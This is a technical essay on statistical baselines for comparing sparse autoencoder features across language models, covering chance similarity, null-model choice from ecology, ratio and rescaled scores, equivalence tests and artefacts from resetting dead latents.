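*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes a case of unreported chance similarity in archetypal SAEs. These SAEs keep their decoder vectors close to weighted averages of data points, which are usually the centres of clusters of activations. On a layer of Pythia-160m, the average cosine between two centres was 0.36, while isotropic random vectors would average 0. Nearly all of this similarity came from the average activation, which every centre contains. Subtracting it lowered the average cosine to 0.002. The public code for archetypal SAEs didn't subtract it, so decoder vectors near these centres would be similar whatever they represented.

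Ecologists argued about both faults decades ago, when they compared real islands with randomised tables of species and islands to test whether competition determines which species live together. Gotelli (2001), in *Research frontiers in null model analysis*, recalls the names that critics gave to the errors. A "Jack Horner effect" occurs when the test tends to find a pattern even in random data. A "Narcissus effect" occurs when the randomised tables already reflect competition, which hides it from the test. For example, one well-known null model preserves the number of islands on which each species lives. If competition has driven a species off half its islands, the randomised tables will keep that reduced number.

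Gotelli points out that a null model can keep as much structure as the data justify, provided that it excludes the mechanism under test. He also recommends trying each null on two kinds of artificial data, one with no pattern and one with a known pattern mixed with noise.

The test on patterned data is easy to forget when the false-positive rate is low, but a test that never rejects anything also has no false positives. Cao and colleagues therefore looked for a false-positive rate of about 5%, rather than the lowest rate, when they compared gene tests. By that standard, statistics based on gene rankings were too conservative against spun brain maps, which made false negatives more likely.

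### A null that hides real sharing

Suppose a latent in network A and a latent in network B both respond to a broad property of a document, whether it contains code or prose, and to a specific one, whether it deals with dates. In each latent, the broad property accounts for 60% of the variance, the specific one for 20%, and unrelated noise for the remaining 20%. If the two properties vary independently, the latents correlate at 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

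We can permute B's documents freely or only among documents of the same type. The second null keeps the similarity between features that comes from document type, but removes the similarity that depends on the individual document.

| What the latents share | Real correlation | Documents permuted freely | Documents permuted within type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both properties | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Only code or prose | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
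| Only dates | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the correlation is no higher than the within-type baseline. That is the right result when testing whether the latents share anything beyond document type, but not when testing whether they share anything at all, since both distinguish code from prose. Researchers faced the same kind of choice when deciding whether to compare brain maps with random genes or with smooth random maps.

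In the top row, the within-type null correctly detects the specific component, but reporting only the excess of 0.20 leaves out most of what the latents share.

*Modeling* (2022), a philosophical paper about neutral theory in ecology, distinguishes two uses of neutral models. Null modelling tests whether a process is responsible for a pattern. Baseline modelling uses deviations from the model to measure how much different processes contribute. According to the paper, confusing the two leads people to accept a model without justification until someone rejects it. For example, if a correlation of 0.62 isn't significantly above the within-type baseline of 0.60, that doesn't establish that document type explains the whole correlation.

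### Ratios, differences and rescaled scores

The ratio of the score to chance is a common measure, but it can mislead even when the baseline is right. Most similarity scores can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the baseline. In Liu's experiments, agreement on the arithmetic transformer was 2.44 times chance, but two identical dictionaries would reach only 3.3 times chance. Agreement on Pythia-410M was about 4.5 times chance, but its baseline is much lower, so its maximum ratio is higher.

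| | Arithmetic transformer | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Chance c | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Agreement s | 0.73 | about 0.50 |
| Ratio s/c | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Highest possible ratio | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| Difference s − c | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Rescaled (s − c)/(1 − c) | 0.61 | 0.44 |

The ratio ranks Pythia-410M first, and would do so even if the arithmetic transformer's dictionaries agreed perfectly. The rescaled score reverses the order.

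The ratio of a score to its baseline becomes even less informative when the baseline is close to zero. In Lan and colleagues' comparison of two Gemma models, the SVCCA score of 0.70 is 78 times its random average, and the RSA score of 0.195 is nearly 500 times its random average. Although the RSA ratio is about six times the SVCCA ratio, few people would conclude that it indicates six times as much sharing.

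A high baseline also limits differences, because a score can't exceed a baseline of 0.95 by more than 0.05. Li allowed for this with a rule, set in advance, that a share had to exceed its baseline q by 0.1 or (1 − q)/2, whichever was smaller. For a baseline of 0.95, the required margin was only 0.025.

Rescaling divides the difference by the largest difference possible. For CKA, this can even recover the true similarity. Take the example from Gröger and colleagues, in which two networks share a signal that would give a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited inputs. With n inputs and d isotropic units per network, the expected score is about

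(d + 0.25n) / (d + n)

and the chance value is d/(d + n). For 4,096 units, this gives:

| Inputs | Score | Chance | Ratio | Difference | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The networks are equally similar in both rows, but only the rescaled score stays the same. Other measures needn't behave this neatly.

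Another option is the z-score, which divides the difference between the observed score and the mean null score by the standard deviation of the null scores. It is useful for measuring evidence but not similarity, because it usually grows with the number of inputs. Gröger and colleagues also found that it can mislead when the null distribution is skewed, as it is for CKA when the layers are wide compared with the number of inputs.

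### Subtracting inherited similarity

Subtracting the score of two untrained networks from the score of two trained ones measures what training contributed only if training adds to the similarity the networks started with and never replaces it.

Suppose 60 of 100 latents match between two untrained networks, and 70 of 100 match after training. Training may have kept the original 60 matches and added 10, or it may have replaced all 60 with other features and produced all 70 matches itself. Subtracting the untrained count from the trained count gives 10 in both cases. Telling them apart requires checking which of the matched latents already had counterparts in the untrained networks.

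The difference between final and initial similarity can even be negative when training produces a lot of agreement. Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of ordinary TopK SAEs whose decoder vectors started at the same cluster centres, so each pair began with a cosine similarity of 1. After training, the average matched similarity was 0.93 on the vision model DINOv2 and 0.89 on Pythia-160m, giving differences of −0.07 and −0.11. Yet SAEs that started from different random vectors reached 0.57 and 0.80. The data clearly lead separate runs to similar dictionaries, but neither the final similarity nor the difference shows this when the runs start out identical.

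Brzozowski and Chung call agreement at the end of training stability, and movement towards agreement from different starting points stabilisation. They recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training. In their test on one layer of Pythia-160m, the average distance between archetypal SAEs with random starts fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while ordinary TopK SAEs ended at about 0.17. In this setting, the archetypal constraint slowed stabilisation, and the stability reported for archetypal SAEs came largely from their shared start. Other layers, models or settings might give a different result.

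### When a calibrated score is zero

Gröger and colleagues set their calibrated score to zero below a threshold that depends on the significance level, so the choice of level can determine whether a weak similarity counts as zero. Suppose the null scores are normally distributed with mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.02, and the real score is 0.135. The calibrated score is 0.011 at the 10% level, 0.002 at the 5% level and zero at the 1% level. Gröger and colleagues found the same trends across models at all three levels, but the choice can change the result for an individual pair. They recommend reporting the p-value as well.

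A calibrated score of zero also doesn't mean that the networks share nothing. In simulations with a real shared signal, scores fell to zero once there was enough noise. Signals spread over ten dimensions remained detectable at higher noise levels than signals in a single dimension. *Caveats for using statistical significance tests in research assessments* (2011) illustrates how arbitrary the boundary of significance can be with a correlation of 0.25, which is significant with 63 observations but not with 61.

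To interpret a negative result, a reader needs to know the test's power, the probability that it detects a real relation of a given size. In the earlier example with 100 documents of 300 tokens, a correlation between two latents had to reach 0.060 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.05, the test will detect it only about 37% of the time. Raising the power to 80% would take nearly 300 documents.

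Searching for partners among 32,768 candidates lowers the power further, because the threshold that keeps false positives at 5% rises to about 0.14. A real counterpart with a true correlation of 0.10 would reach that threshold only about 8% of the time.

The number of SAEs matters in a similar way. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives each latent a probability of reappearing in another training run. A latent with a 20% probability has about a 17% chance of appearing in none of eight other runs. So some of the 35% of latents that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of nine SAEs might well appear in a tenth.

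A valid null can still give a weak test if the statistic ignores an important source of variation. *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated networks in which some actors are more active than others. The permutation tests had the correct false-positive rate whether or not the model accounted for these differences. But they detected a moderate effect in at least 99.9% of simulations when the model accounted for them, and in only 23% to 32% when it didn't, because the unexplained variation widened the null distribution.

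### Testing for negligible similarity

To argue that two networks share almost nothing, a researcher needs an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest similarity that would still be negligible for their purpose. They then usually run two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the true value is at or above the margin, and one against the hypothesis that it is at or below minus the margin. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margins, and the researcher can conclude that any relation is negligible.

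Suppose the two latents have an observed correlation of 0.02:

| Documents | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Within ±0.05? | Within ±0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.03 to 0.07 | No | Not established | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.004 to 0.036 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With 1,000 documents, the correlation is statistically significant but negligible by either margin. With 100 documents and a margin of 0.05, the result is inconclusive. *Confirming the Null* (2024) argues that an inconclusive equivalence test shouldn't constrain what an investigator believes.

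The interval has to come from resampling the real pairs, for example with the document bootstrap, because shuffled scores can't rule out a small relation.

A pass rate of zero is sometimes strong evidence. When Li tested matches between trained SAEs and SAEs with random decoder vectors, none of the 3,200 pairs in a setting passed the deletion test. If the pairs were independent, the true pass rate would be below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. But the pairs involve only 640 different latents, so 0.5% is a safer upper limit. To check that the test could detect a match, Li also compared each SAE with a copy whose latents were reordered and rescaled without changing what they contributed, and all 640 of those pairs passed.

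### Agreement from resetting dead latents

A correctly computed random-direction baseline can still fail to reveal an artefact of training. Many SAEs develop dead latents, which no longer fire on any input, and some training recipes periodically reset them. In Liu's arithmetic transformer, resetting raised the agreement between seeds to 0.888 at epoch 10, almost three times the random-direction baseline and well above the 0.73 that TopK SAEs eventually reached. Anyone who stopped there would have reported excellent agreement, but it then fell below that of SAEs trained without resetting.

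A common way of resetting latents suggests how this could happen. The procedure in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* picks random inputs and computes each one's residual, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It scales these residuals to length 1 and uses them as the new decoder vectors. Early in training, the parts that SAEs from different seeds fail to reconstruct may be very similar.

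Suppose every residual has a cosine of 0.9 with one common direction and is otherwise random. Two residuals will then have an average cosine of 0.81, and the best match among 2,048 of them in 128 dimensions will be about 0.87. That is close to Liu's peak, even though the individual latents have nothing specific in common. This is only a possible explanation, since the transformer's residuals may have been different.

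A better null at this point in training would match two random sets of residuals, drawn separately, one from each SAE. Training for longer is another check, because the agreement should last if the data support it. Such artefacts will matter more if developers start to optimise for agreement.

### One score against four baselines

Suppose we train SAEs on two language models with the same tokenizer and match their latents by firing strength. The average correlation of the best matches is 0.50. We then repeat the whole search under four baselines, with these hypothetical results:

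| Baseline | Score | What an observed score of 0.50 permits us to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Permute one model's documents | 0.13 | The latents respond to something in common in these documents |
| Permute documents within each type | 0.35 | They have more in common than document type |
| Replace one SAE's latents with random directions | 0.28 | Its learned latents match better than arbitrary directions in the same activation space |
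| Randomise the weights of both models and retrain the SAEs | 0.52 | The average provides no evidence that the matches depend on training the models |

We assume the differences from the first three baselines are larger than the sampling error. All four conclusions can be true at once. The models share features in the sense that their latents respond to the same properties of the text, but the average doesn't establish that the models learned this.

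The random-direction baseline usually changes more than an SAE's directions. In Li's experiments on the vision model SigLIP, SAEs with random decoder vectors had 929 active latents per token and left 14% of the variance unexplained, compared with 223 and 10% for trained SAEs. Differences in sparsity or reconstruction could therefore account for part of a gap in matching between trained SAEs and the baseline.

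The comparison with untrained models also leaves room for learned similarity. Suppose that 90% of the latents from the untrained models respond to a single token, but only half of those from the trained models do. The average correlations could then be:

| | Single-token latents | Other latents | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Trained models | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

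The overall average hardly changes because training has replaced many single-token latents with others that match almost as well. Among latents that respond to more than one token, agreement rises from 0.16 in the untrained models to 0.44 in the trained ones. For these latents, comparison with the untrained baseline supports the claim that training made the models more alike.
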